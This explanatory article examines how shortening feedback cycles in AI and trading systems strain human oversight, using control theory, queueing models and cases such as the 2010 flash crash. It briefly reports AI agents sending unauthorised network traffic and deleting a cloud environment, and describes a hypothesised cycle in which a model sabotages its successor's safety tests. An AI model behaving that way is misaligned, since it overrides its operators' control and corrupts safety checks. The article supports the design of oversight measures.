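# Shrinking feedback loops in learning systems and the limits of real-time human control

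## What a feedback cycle is and how people could fall behind it

A learning system is a computer system whose behaviour changes with the results of its past actions. It acts, receives feedback, is updated and acts again, and each such round is a feedback cycle. Engineers also call this a closed loop, because the outputs of each round become inputs to the next. The loop may or may not include a human step. Spam filters, social media feeds and AI models that write software all work this way, in cycles lasting from a fraction of a second to a year or more.

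Many of these cycles have become shorter. Some researchers in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, argue that the cycles will keep getting shorter until people can no longer notice, judge and correct a problem before the next one begins.

### The six stages of a cycle

An email provider's spam filter shows the whole sequence on a small scale.

1. **Act.** The filter moves an incoming message to the junk folder.
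2. **Record.** The recipient finds the message and drags it back to the inbox, and the provider's servers log the move.
3. **Score.** A program counts the move as a mistake by the filter.
4. **Update.** The provider retrains the filter on the past week's mistakes.
5. **Check.** Engineers run the new version on a fixed collection of messages, to make sure that it does not hide letters from banks.
6. **Release.** The provider installs the new version, and the filter goes back to sorting mail.

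If the stages run one after another, the cycle takes as long as all of them combined, and computing may be a small part of that time. For example, sorting a message takes milliseconds, but the recipient may not open the junk folder for days.

The same sequence can also preserve a mistake. Suppose many people mark a clinic's newsletter as junk because that is easier than unsubscribing. The scoring program treats each click as correct, and the next version of the filter starts to hide the clinic's appointment reminders too. Patients who never look in the junk folder don't report the mistake, so the data for each later update lacks their corrections. The engineers could catch the problem at the check, but only if their test collection contains appointment reminders.

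### Decision, update and generation cycles

Three different cycles are called feedback loops, and they run at very different speeds. A *decision cycle* runs from a system's observation, through its action, to its next observation, and the system itself does not change. An *update cycle* runs from a deployed model's behaviour to the release of a version that has learned from feedback on that behaviour. A *generation cycle* runs from one model to a more capable successor that it helped build. The spam filter has only the first two. The third has appeared at AI companies, where models now write most of the code that goes into the next models. If each successor builds a more capable one, the process is called recursive self-improvement.

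A person can control the other two cycles without taking part in the decision cycle. Nobody approves the filter's individual verdicts, but engineers choose what counts as a mistake and which version to release. If a release turns out badly, they can do a rollback, restoring last week's version from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model). *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes human oversight in such layers. In its hospital example, a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient in real time. A system designer watches for a decline in accuracy over many patients and eventually retrains the system, and a compliance officer can order the retraining. The slower layers use data from days or weeks, which can reveal problems that no single decision would, such as unequal treatment of two groups of patients.

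*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) reaches a similar position from control theory. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argues that someone can lose control at one level and keep it at a higher one. For example, a delivery company does not steer its trucks, but if one driver crashes, it can still deliver the parcels with a replacement truck.

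This comfort doesn't extend to irreversible damage, because a rollback restores the model but doesn't reverse the effects of its actions on the world. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency stops and rollbacks may be ineffective for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) when their actions are irreversible.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) concludes that control over decisions of this kind exists only if someone can prevent or constrain them beforehand.

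### In, on and out of the loop

A person is *in the loop* when the system needs their approval for each action. A person *on the loop* watches and can intervene, and a person *out of the loop* learns of the action only afterwards. These terms don't specify how much time the person has. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, cites reports of officers who were in the loop but approved an AI targeting system's outputs in as little as twenty seconds, without examining how it had classified the target.

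Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, would drop the loop metaphor for most deployed systems. A loop is a path that returns to its starting point, as in a robot whose sensors feed a controller that drives its motors. A loan decision does not routinely flow back to the sources of the data behind it. They accept the word for systems that learn from human corrections, but add that nobody designed those loops to provide oversight. The spam filter supports their point, since its users give it feedback all day without overseeing it.

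### How long people take to respond

Response time is the time people need to notice a problem, judge it, decide what to do and make the correction take effect. It depends heavily on who has to respond.

| Response | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Simple reaction | Pressing a button when a light comes on | About a quarter of a second |
| Taking over from an automated car | Getting back to the controls after an alarm, in simulator experiments | Typically two or three seconds |
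| Repair by an engineering team | Amazon's cloud service after an AI agent deleted and rewrote one of its environments in December 2025, as Chin and colleagues recount | More than 13 hours |
| Safety evaluation before release | OpenAI's GPT-4, from the end of training in August 2022 to release in March 2023 | About seven months |
| New law | The EU's AI Act, from proposal in April 2021 to entry into force in August 2024 | More than three years |

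The last figure is roughly 400 million times the first, so "too fast for people" means little without a stated timescale. A mail filter sorts messages in milliseconds, faster than anyone can react, but engineers have plenty of time between its weekly updates. A model that changes every few hours leaves time for a human reaction, but not for a safety evaluation that takes weeks. If a new generation arrived every six months, the evaluation team might keep up, but several generations would pass before a legislature could respond.

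Noticing and judging can take far longer than acting. In 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. Chin and colleagues note that its driving system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but failed to classify her correctly or predict her path. A ready driver could have braked in that time. At OpenAI, engineers saw unauthorised network traffic from AI agents in May 2026 but grasped its wider significance only after an audit in July. Rosenbacke and colleagues think this lag of about two months is worth measuring in its own right. They want companies to publish how long each new model took to build and how long an independent team took to complete a review whose contents were fixed in advance. They call the second duration "time to check" because a review has a definite end, which understanding may not have.

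When feedback comes too quickly for an overseer to react, they have to act on a prediction instead. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies a method from safety engineering to AI, raises this possibility but expresses doubt that people can predict a complex, fast system well.

### Wiener and Good

The mathematician Norbert Wiener described this worry in the journal *Science* in May 1960, before the systems it now concerns existed. Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, he granted that people might in principle understand any machine they built, but warned that they could do so long after it had finished its task, when their criticism would be useless. He compared this to a driver who hits a wall before their senses warn them.

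Wiener's main example was a program that played checkers. It stopped from time to time to review its past games and reweight the factors it used to choose moves, which we would now call an update cycle. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener also saw that the power to stop a machine is of little use without timely information. The owner of an automated bottle factory may go bankrupt on unsold stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Reacting faster would not have helped the owner, and the machine did not need to be fast to cause the problem. Wiener thought the problem came from coupling two controllers that work on very different time scales, whichever is faster.

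The idea of a generation cycle, in which machines design their successors, comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good does not say in this passage how long each round of redesign would take. The description fits an explosion over decades or over weeks, but people would have far less time to make a correction if it took weeks.

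### The argument in five steps

The present-day argument joins Wiener's concern about time scales to competition between organisations. It runs as follows.

1. Whoever runs the faster cycle gains an advantage over rivals. (An empirical claim, about competition.)
2. Automation shortens one stage of the cycle after another. (An empirical claim, about technology.)
3. The human step becomes the slowest. (Arithmetic, given step 2 and people who do not speed up as well.)
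4. Organisations thin out the human step or remove it. (An empirical claim, about how organisations behave.)
5. Errors then compound over several cycles before anyone can act. (An empirical claim, and the hardest to test in advance.)

Much of the evidence for the first step concerns what companies expect. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, quotes the industry's prediction that an early advantage could grow into a lasting lead once models help to build their successors. Nobody knows yet whether such a lead would last, but the expectation can still drive a race because, as Rosenbacke and colleagues observe, each company can slow its own pace but not that of the others.

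To illustrate the third step, suppose a cycle takes ten days, with nine days of machine work and one of human review. Dropping the review saves a tenth of the time. If automation makes the machine work ten times faster, the cycle takes 1.9 days, the review fills more than half of it, and dropping the review more than doubles the speed. This follows from Amdahl's law, the principle that the part of a process that hasn't been accelerated limits the speed of the whole. Pistillo and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, whose Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Without the waiting, the same sessions would finish in a fifth of the time, though the research might not advance five times as fast.

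The pressure on the human step therefore grows as everything around it speeds up, and human review at AI companies has begun to thin out. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and people review about 50 of them. But Pistillo and colleagues also find that people still set the broad direction of research and decide on major training runs and releases. So the fourth step already holds for the review of single actions, but it is still a forecast for the decisions that govern the update and generation cycles.

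The fifth step is the weakest. Pistillo and colleagues describe a "misalignment cycle", in which a model with unintended goals shapes the training of its successor or sabotages its safety tests, and each generation inherits the fault and is more capable than the last. They present this as a danger, not as something observed across generations. Errors also need not grow, because a short cycle speeds up repair too. A spam filter that retrains daily can correct a mistake by the next day, while one that retrains monthly would repeat it for weeks. An error compounds only if the score and the check both miss it, as they did with the hidden appointment reminders, and each round builds on the last.

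There is also an objection to the second step. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that some stages are hard to speed up, however intelligent the system, because physical experiments take time and major breakthroughs need months to years. This objection is strongest in fields such as drug development and weaker for software, where a test may itself be a program.

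The same paper counts compulsory authorisation as a brake that slows the most efficient systems most, since they have little idle time to absorb the delay. The third step uses the same arithmetic but reaches the opposite conclusion, and the difference depends on who can remove the human step. A company can drop a review it introduced itself once the review takes up half the cycle, but it cannot drop an authorisation that the law requires, however much the wait slows it down, unless it first persuades legislators to change the law.

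## How much delay a human overseer can afford

### Errors that grow while people respond

The faster an error grows, the less time people have to correct it. Suppose a spam filter wrongly hides 100 messages a day, and each update raises that number by 10% because people rarely complain about mail they never saw. The engineers need three days to notice the trend, find the cause and deploy a fix. With weekly updates, the filter hides about 104 messages a day by the time the fix arrives. With an update every five hours, 14.4 updates fit into the three days and the number reaches about 395 (100 × 1.1^14.4). A fix sized for the 100 messages the engineers saw would leave about three-quarters of the errors in place.

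They could make the fix stronger, but only up to a point. Control theory, the mathematics of steering systems by feedback, describes the situation with one equation. Let x(t) be the size of the error at time t, a its growth rate, τ (the Greek letter tau) the response time and k the strength of the correction. Then:

rate of change of x = a · x(t) − k · x(t − τ)

The first term is the growth, and the second is the correction, which is proportional to the error people saw a time τ earlier. Two requirements limit the choice of k.

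- k must be greater than a. Otherwise even a steady error adds more than the correction takes away.
- k must not be much greater than 1/τ. Once the error has gone, corrections to the old error keep arriving for a further time τ. If they are too strong, they push the system past its target, and the next corrections, which are just as late, push it back even further.

So k must lie above a and below roughly 1/τ, which is possible only if aτ is below 1. The exact upper limit on k is between 1/τ and 1.57/τ, and it falls to 1/τ as aτ approaches 1, where no workable value of k remains. Kunisch and Rodrigues (2025) prove in *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay* that once τ reaches 1/a, the system described by the equation above is unstable however strong the correction is.

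Growth of 10% per update corresponds to a continuous rate of about 0.095 per update (the natural logarithm of 1.1). Multiplying this rate by the number of updates that occur during the response time gives aτ.

| Time between updates | Updates in three days | aτ | Hidden messages a day when the fix arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five hours | 14.4 | 1.37 | 395 |
| One day | 3 | 0.29 | 133 |
| One week | 0.43 | 0.04 | 104 |

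The limit of 1 corresponds to a delay of about 10.5 updates. At this growth rate, people can tolerate a delay of ten updates, whether updates come hourly or monthly. If a team needs three days to respond, updates must be at least about seven hours apart.

In practice the limit is lower, because the margin for error shrinks as the delay approaches the theoretical limit. By the formula in Kunisch and Rodrigues, any correction strength from just above a to almost 38 times a will work when aτ is 0.04. When aτ is 0.9, the strongest workable correction is only 17% stronger than the weakest, and few engineers know their system well enough to choose a strength within that range.

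The model is simplified. Real errors rarely grow at a constant rate, and they eventually stop growing, since a filter can't hide more mail than people receive. The comparison in the table also assumes that every update adds 10%, however much feedback went into it. A weekly update learns from about 34 times as much feedback as a five-hourly one. If it also did as much damage as 34 five-hourly updates, the slower schedule would offer no such protection. Frequent updates are therefore dangerous only to the extent that they raise the error's growth per day. An error that doesn't feed on itself (a = 0) is much easier to correct, because a gentle enough correction will remove it however long the delay.

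The response time can also include waits that are easy to overlook. If a fix can only go out with the next weekly update, a three-day response may take ten days, although aτ is then still only 0.14. The time between checks of the system also counts. Chin and colleagues call the ability to sense and act often enough "temporal variety". One of their examples is a security guard who passes an entrance every three minutes, which gives an intruder two and a half minutes to enter unseen each time.

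### Prediction and its price

Someone who can predict an error can act on its future size instead of its past size. Kunisch and Rodrigues design a controller that estimates the present state from sensor readings, calculates how that state will change during the delay and chooses the correction to match. *An LMI Condition for the Robustness of Constant-Delay Linear Predictor Feedback* (2019) reports that such methods can control unstable systems even when the delay is large. But the calculation assumes a particular delay, and researchers now study how well it works when the real delay is different.

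Delay also imposes a limit that no controller can avoid, which Leong and Doyle (2016) explain in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* using a person balancing a stick on one palm. The hand responds about 0.3 seconds after the stick moves. A short stick falls faster than a long one, so it moves further in that time and is harder to balance. They prove that every controller, human or machine, amplifies measurement noise by a factor of at least e^(aτ) in the worst case, where a is the rate at which the stick falls away from upright and τ is the delay. For someone watching the tip, their formula gives a factor of at least 2.6 for a stick with an effective length of one metre and at least 6.7 for one of 25 centimetres.

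For the spam filter, the same bound is 1.04 with weekly updates and 3.9 with updates every five hours. On the faster schedule, even the best possible controller would amplify a misreading of the error almost fourfold in the worst case. The engineers would also need a model of the filter to make the forecast, and every update changes the filter.

### The slowest stage

A company chooses how often it updates its system, so it could stay well below the limit. The pressure to go faster comes partly from competition and partly from the growing share of each cycle that human review takes up as the other steps speed up. For example, a 100-hour cycle might have 40 hours of coding, 40 of training and 20 of human review. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the cycle falls to 64 hours and review's share rises from 20% to about 31%. If AI then makes the training ten times faster too, the cycle falls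 to 28 hours and review takes up about 71% of it.

| | Coding | Training | Review | Whole cycle | Review's share | Speed-up from dropping review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40 h | 40 h | 20 h | 100 h | 20% | 1.25 times |
| Faster coding | 4 h | 40 h | 20 h | 64 h | 31% | 1.45 times |
| Faster coding and training | 4 h | 4 h | 20 h | 28 h | 71% | 3.5 times |

The reviewers work as they did before, but the company has more and more to gain from dropping the review. If it keeps the review, faster coding or training cannot bring the cycle below 20 hours.

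Under Amdahl's law, if a stage takes up a fraction f of the cycle and becomes s times faster, the whole cycle becomes 1/((1 − f) + f/s) times faster. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in chip design, applies the law to a stage that takes up a fifth of the time. Making that stage 20 times faster makes the whole only 1.235 times faster, and making it instantaneous would make the whole 1.25 times faster.

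The paper adds that real stages overlap. If the reviewers check the code while the training runs, the original cycle takes 80 hours and review adds nothing to it. After both accelerations, the cycle takes 24 hours, and everything else spends 16 of them waiting for the reviewers. Overlap therefore postpones the pressure without removing it, and it risks wasting a training run on a change the reviewers reject.

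Software development already follows this pattern. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They found that AI tools, up to and including autonomous agents, raised the number of commits (saved changes) by 180% but releases by only 30%, and they attribute the gap to human bottlenecks. Review is an obvious candidate. One practitioner in *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026) estimates that manually reviewing an AI-written program takes three to four times as long as generating it.

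*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a software company whose code output grew faster than its number of reviewers. In June 2025 the chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output of pull requests (proposed code changes). By April 2026 the company was handling 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, with only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human review also became shallower, with the share of pull requests that received written comments from reviewers falling from 39% to 21%.

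It is less clear that the change did harm. The share of code changes that were later undone stayed flat, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But He and colleagues note that this measure misses many defects and is a poor guide to how maintainable the code is. Thinner review is not inevitable, either. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) finds that in public GitHub projects, people review agents' pull requests less often than human ones, but the unreviewed share has fallen steadily.

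### More changes than reviewers can check

Even when each check is quick, review can fail because the backlog grows without limit whenever changes arrive, on average, faster than the team can check them. If a team can check 50 changes a day and 60 arrive, the backlog grows by ten a day. After 100 days it reaches 1,000, and a new change has to wait 20 days for review. Tools that double the team's speed would clear the backlog, but it would grow again once arrivals passed 100 a day.

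*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes a way to review AI output in fields where mistakes have serious consequences. It shows that if the volume of output keeps growing, a human team of fixed capacity can keep its backlog bounded only by taking on a smaller and smaller share for review. If the volume doubles every year, that share has to halve each year.

The backlog also worsens the delay problem by lengthening the response time. On the weekly schedule, the engineers' three-day response time left a very wide margin. But if reports of faults in the spam filter waited in the same queue as everything else, and that queue grew by ten items a day, aτ would pass 1 after roughly 350 days, even if the filter and the engineers kept working at the same speed.

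Waits become long well before a team reaches full capacity, because arrivals bunch together and some checks take longer than others. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model this with a standard queueing formula in which the average wait is proportional to ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the fraction of time reviewers are busy. The ratio is 4 when reviewers are busy 80% of the time and 19 when they are busy 95% of the time, so that increase in workload makes the average wait almost five times as long.

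Their model also explains why a conscientious reviewer might check less under pressure. Each minute spent on one item delays all the others, so as the queue grows, it makes sense to reserve attention for the items that look most dangerous. In one worked case, when risky drafts become more common, the best cut-off for passing a draft unchecked rises from an 11% chance of error to 33%. The reviewer then checks less often even though errors are more frequent.

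Real people have those failings too. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, describe reviewers who come to trust automated outputs too much, or who approve by reflex after too many requests. This decline can go unnoticed for a long time because approvals keep coming. Reid and colleagues recommend slipping known errors into the queue and comparing how many the reviewers catch under normal load with how many they catch when they have plenty of time.

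AI assistance doesn't automatically shorten the queue either. In another of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, it cuts the average human time per task from 60 minutes to 51. But 15% of the drafts contain errors that escape review and later take a long time to repair. These repairs delay the tasks behind them, so tasks wait longer than they did without AI unless the team was already busy more than about 76% of the time.

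### Controls that don't depend on human speed

All these calculations assume that a person reacts to each problem as it comes. People can instead decide beforehand what a system may do, or arrange things so that a late decision still helps.

A program can check every proposed action against a rule set in advance and block violations in a fraction of a second. In *SARC*, Besanson (2026) proposed such a check for AI agents and tested it on a simulated purchasing task. With exact rules, no forbidden purchase went through. When Besanson added faults to the rules and to the system that enforced them, violations rose in line with those faults.

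A limit therefore needs a rule that defines the harm in terms a program can check, and a gate that no action can bypass. The rule is usually harder to get right. A rule against hiding mail from any sender the recipient has written to would have let some of the clinic's appointment reminders through, but someone has to think of it before the reminders disappear. People also have to revise the rules as the system changes. If updates produce new kinds of failure faster than people can write rules for them, human oversight is again too slow.

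Some actions are too varied for a rule to cover, so the gate has to refer them to a person. Besanson would compare the expected wait for an answer with the time in which the action can still be undone. If the wait is longer, the operator has to add staff, tighten the rule or block the action by default.

An automatic brake halts or slows a system when a measurement crosses a threshold. Stock exchanges, for example, suspend trading after a sharp fall in prices. The spam filter's owner could freeze all updates if the number of hidden messages rose by more than 20% in a week. If each update raised that number by 10%, the brake would act after two updates. With an update every five hours, that would take ten hours, while the engineers would need three days.

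An automatic brake works only if the measurement that triggers it changes before serious damage occurs, and if ordinary fluctuations don't trip it so often that someone switches it off. The system also needs a safe way to stop, which is easier for a filter that can keep running last week's version than for an aircraft, which can't pause in mid-air. The brake must also reach everything that is running. Reid and colleagues warn that when an operator shuts down an agent, any agents it started may continue unseen, so the shutdown signal must pass down to them and each should have a time limit. They also suggest a brake that slows or pauses agents when the review queue exceeds what the reviewers can handle. After any halt, people still have to find the cause and decide when to restart, but the error is no longer growing while they do it.

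A late correction does less harm when the action is easy to undo. Undoing a fault in a model requires a checkpoint from before the fault began. On the five-hourly release schedule, the last clean version is 15 releases old after three days, so a company that keeps only the latest ten can no longer restore it.

The reversal also has to remove the error everywhere it has been stored. Reid and colleagues describe a public experiment called AI Village, in which AI agents from several companies shared a digital workspace. One agent invented a list of 93 contacts, and another created an empty file with a matching name. Four agents spent four days looking for the list while people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. The mistake persisted because of the file and the agents' stored memories, and restoring the models alone would have left both in place.

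Irreversible actions still need approval in advance. Reid and colleagues would let automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and send irreversible or unfamiliar ones to people, who would then have time to review them properly. This depends on sorting the actions correctly and giving reviewers the authority to stop an agent as well as approve its requests.

A company can release updates less often to give people more time to respond. With one update a day instead of one every five hours, the spam filter's error would grow by a third during the three-day response instead of almost quadrupling. But the slower schedule must also reduce the total amount of change. If the company packs the same changes into fewer, larger updates, the error may grow just as fast per day, and reviewers will have just as much to read. The company also needs a way to release urgent repairs outside the schedule.

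*Flow-by-Flow* proposes a fixed cap on the hours of review in each period to protect the reviewers directly. The cap limits their workload however much arrives, but the backlog will stay bounded only if the organisation also restricts what enters the queue. Someone then has to decide what happens to the work that is kept out.

Rivals can take advantage of slower release more easily than of the other three controls. A company that waits alone loses time in every cycle, and if each model helps build the next, the delays may add up across generations. The company can keep to the slower pace only if it can withstand the lost time or if its competitors have to wait too.

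## Stock trading: decisions in microseconds and automatic halts

Stock markets have the longest measured record of decision cycles becoming shorter than human reaction times. Most of the algorithms in that record did not learn. They compared prices with a fixed rule and sent orders, and the rule stayed the same until a programmer changed it. The time between a price change and the order responding to it, which traders call latency, shrank, but people still controlled when the rules were updated.

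### From milliseconds to microseconds

In the 1990s, people on trading floors and at desks still handled most financial trades. By 2005, computers were competing to trade fastest, and Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, measured how that competition developed. They compared two products that track the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies: the E-mini, a futures contract traded in Chicago, and a fund whose shares trade in and around New York. When the price of one moves, the other should follow, and until it does, a trader can buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one at a nearly certain profit. The median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. The profit on each one hardly changed, but traders had to be faster every year to capture it.

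A few years later, traders were beating each other by microseconds (millionths of a second). For *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) obtained every message that traders exchanged with the London Stock Exchange about its 350 largest companies over nine weeks in autumn 2015. Ordinary market data omit orders that arrive too late, so people outside the exchange could not see who had lost a race or even that one had happened. Using the full set of messages, Aquilina and colleagues counted 537 races a day in the average large stock, about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds, and a simple human reaction takes at least 25,000 times as long.

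For the average large stock, a day's races lasted a total of 0.043 seconds but accounted for more than a fifth of the day's trading. In about 4% of races, the message that reached the exchange second won, because the exchange's computers add small random delays.

### Why every firm has to keep up

Distance sets the lower limit on latency. Chicago and New York are about 1,150 kilometres apart, and light travels through glass fibre at roughly 200,000 kilometres a second, so a signal needs at least about 11.5 milliseconds to make the round trip by cable. In 2010 Spread Networks finished a nearly straight cable between the two cities, at an estimated cost of $300 million, which cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13. Microwaves travel through air about 50% faster than light travels through glass, so trading firms soon moved to chains of radio towers.

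Trading firms rent space next to the exchange's machines to shorten the distance their messages travel. Firms that are equally close compete on hardware, building their algorithms into chips instead of running them as software. The last part of the delay occurs at the exchange, where the matching engine (the program that pairs buyers with sellers) handles messages one at a time in order of arrival.

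This queue turns shared news into a race. Suppose a market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy and sell all day, is offering a share at £10.00 when news makes it worth £10.02. The market maker sends a cancellation while its rivals send orders to buy at the old price, and the engine acts on whichever message it reaches first. If the market maker and three rivals are equally fast, the cancellation comes first only one time in four. If the market maker is slower than its rivals, it loses every time. Market makers pass this risk on to all investors by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices.

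The average race in London was worth about £2, and six firms won 82% of the races. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that such races are worth about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. This is direct evidence that a faster cycle brings an advantage in trading, whereas the same claim about AI companies rests largely on expectation. The advantage is purely relative, however. If every firm halves its latency, each wins as often as before, even though all of them have paid for the equipment.

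### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The best-documented failure of fast trading happened on the afternoon of May 6, 2010, when investors were worried about Greek government debt. The US regulators of shares and futures, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reconstructed it in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

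| Time in New York | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:30 p.m. | Standing orders to buy E-mini contracts have shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion |
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company starts an algorithm to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, who had built up a holding of about 3,300 contracts, sell some 2,000, and the price falls by about 3% |
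| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade more than 27,000 contracts, mostly passing them back and forth, and the price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The Chicago exchange's automatic brake stops E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then climbs |
| 2:45 to 3:00 | Buyers disappear from many individual stocks, some of which trade at one cent |
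| 2:51 | The fund company's algorithm finishes selling |
| About 3:00 | Most prices are back to normal |

The fund company had set its algorithm to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". That rule is safe only if heavy trading means that there are plenty of buyers. When the high-frequency traders began to trade the same contracts among themselves, volume rose without any new buyers, and the algorithm sold faster. It finished selling in 20 minutes. The company had earlier needed more than five hours to sell as many contracts, using a combination of manual trading and algorithms that took account of price.

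The five-second pause was too short for anyone to assess the situation, but selling pressure eased, some buyers returned, and the contract reopened at 1056.75 points. Duffy (2010), the head of the company that runs the exchange, told the US Senate that it reached 1097 within three minutes. The big seller's algorithm kept selling for more than five minutes while prices rose, so the recovery didn't depend on it stopping. This is a single case, however, and the price might have turned at that moment without the pause.

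Automatic pauses also contributed to the second half of the crash. Many trading firms had programmed their own systems to stop when prices moved too far, so that staff could assess the market before restarting. Staff had to work out whether the data were wrong, whether the exchanges would later cancel trades, and whether a catastrophe had happened that they had not heard about. Many firms withdrew altogether. Others went back to trading by hand but could follow only a few stocks, because volume had risen almost tenfold. Each pause protected the firm that made it, but together the pauses removed the buyers from the market. Investors' sell orders were then matched with placeholder offers to buy at a cent a share, which market makers had posted only to meet a formal requirement to quote a price. The futures exchange had avoided this problem by halting trading for everyone at once.

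That evening the exchanges agreed to cancel every trade made at a price 60% or more away from the stock's 2:40 price, more than 20,000 trades in all. Investors who had sold at half the 2:40 price were still bound by their trades.

The causes of the crash are still in dispute. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, used records that identified each trading account and concluded that high-frequency traders made the crash worse but did not cause it. These traders tended to buy or sell the last contracts available at a given price just before it moved, leaving slower firms with the loss. In 2015 the US government accused Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from London, of contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means misleading other traders with orders one intends to cancel. Peterson (2015), in *More on "Flash Crash, or Flash in a Pan?"*, puts Sarao's alleged profits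 at $40 million. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, studied the day millisecond by millisecond and found it highly unlikely that Sarao's orders could have caused the crash. Like the regulators, they blamed the state of the market and how the large sale was carried out. The official explanation took nearly five months to produce, although the steepest part of the crash lasted only four and a half minutes, and researchers were still arguing about the causes six years later.

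### Price spikes too short for a human reaction

Most sudden price movements are far smaller and end before anyone could notice them. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013), in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, argued that below about one second the market enters a phase in which only machines set prices. An earlier version, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), bases this claim on 18,520 crashes and spikes in US stocks between 2006 and 2011, more than ten per trading day. In each, the price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction, by more than 0.8% in total, within 1.5 seconds. Two of the examples lasted 25 milliseconds.

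Johnson and colleagues based their claim that there is a separate phase on the sizes of these events. The sizes of those lasting longer than a second followed a power law, as is usual in financial markets, with movements becoming rarer at a steady rate as their size increases. The pattern broke down when they included shorter events. For crashes, the change began at about 650 milliseconds, roughly the time a chess grandmaster needs to see that the king is in checkmate.

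They explained the break with a model in which each trader picks a strategy that responds to the last *m* price movements. The model has 2^(m+1) distinct strategies. A fast program has little time to process past prices, so *m* is small. With *m* = 3 there are only 16 strategies, so in a market of 1,000 traders about 60 would share each one and buy or sell together. With *m* = 12 there are 8,192, and few traders would share a strategy. Price swings grow in proportion to the number of traders in the crowded market, but only with its square root in the varied one. Quadrupling the number of traders would therefore quadruple the swings in the crowded market but only double them in the varied one.

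Other researchers have found simpler explanations. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) attributes the spikes to US trading rules and to the division of trading among many exchanges. The rules protect only the best price on each exchange, and a special type of order lets a trader sweep through the worse prices behind it. *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* (Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, 2018) found that in at least 60% of cases a single order accounted for the largest part of the price change. One large order that uses up ten price levels would produce ten falls in a row and meet the definition without any interaction between algorithms. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) compared several years and again found that the main factor was liquidity, the number of shares available near the current price.

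This criticism weakens the idea of a separate machine ecology, but a spike is still over before a person can act, whether one order or a thousand interacting programs caused it. The damage can also last longer than the spike. Prices recovered completely within the next hundred trades in fewer than 40% of the events that Braun and colleagues studied.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million while its staff watched. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to an incomplete software installation. A technician had put new code on only seven of the eight servers running Knight's order router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on a function called Power Peg. Knight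 had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had never deleted it, and in 2005 programmers had moved the counter that stopped it when an order was complete. When the market opened, the switch turned on Power Peg on the eighth server, which kept sending orders for customers whose orders had already been filled.

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 a second. The eventual loss averaged about $10 million a minute.

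Starting at 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the opening, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 e-mails that mentioned Power Peg. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior employees saw a huge position building in an account with a limit of $2 million. Their monitoring screen didn't display the limit or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its engineers searched for the fault while the router kept trading. To try to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function on those servers too.

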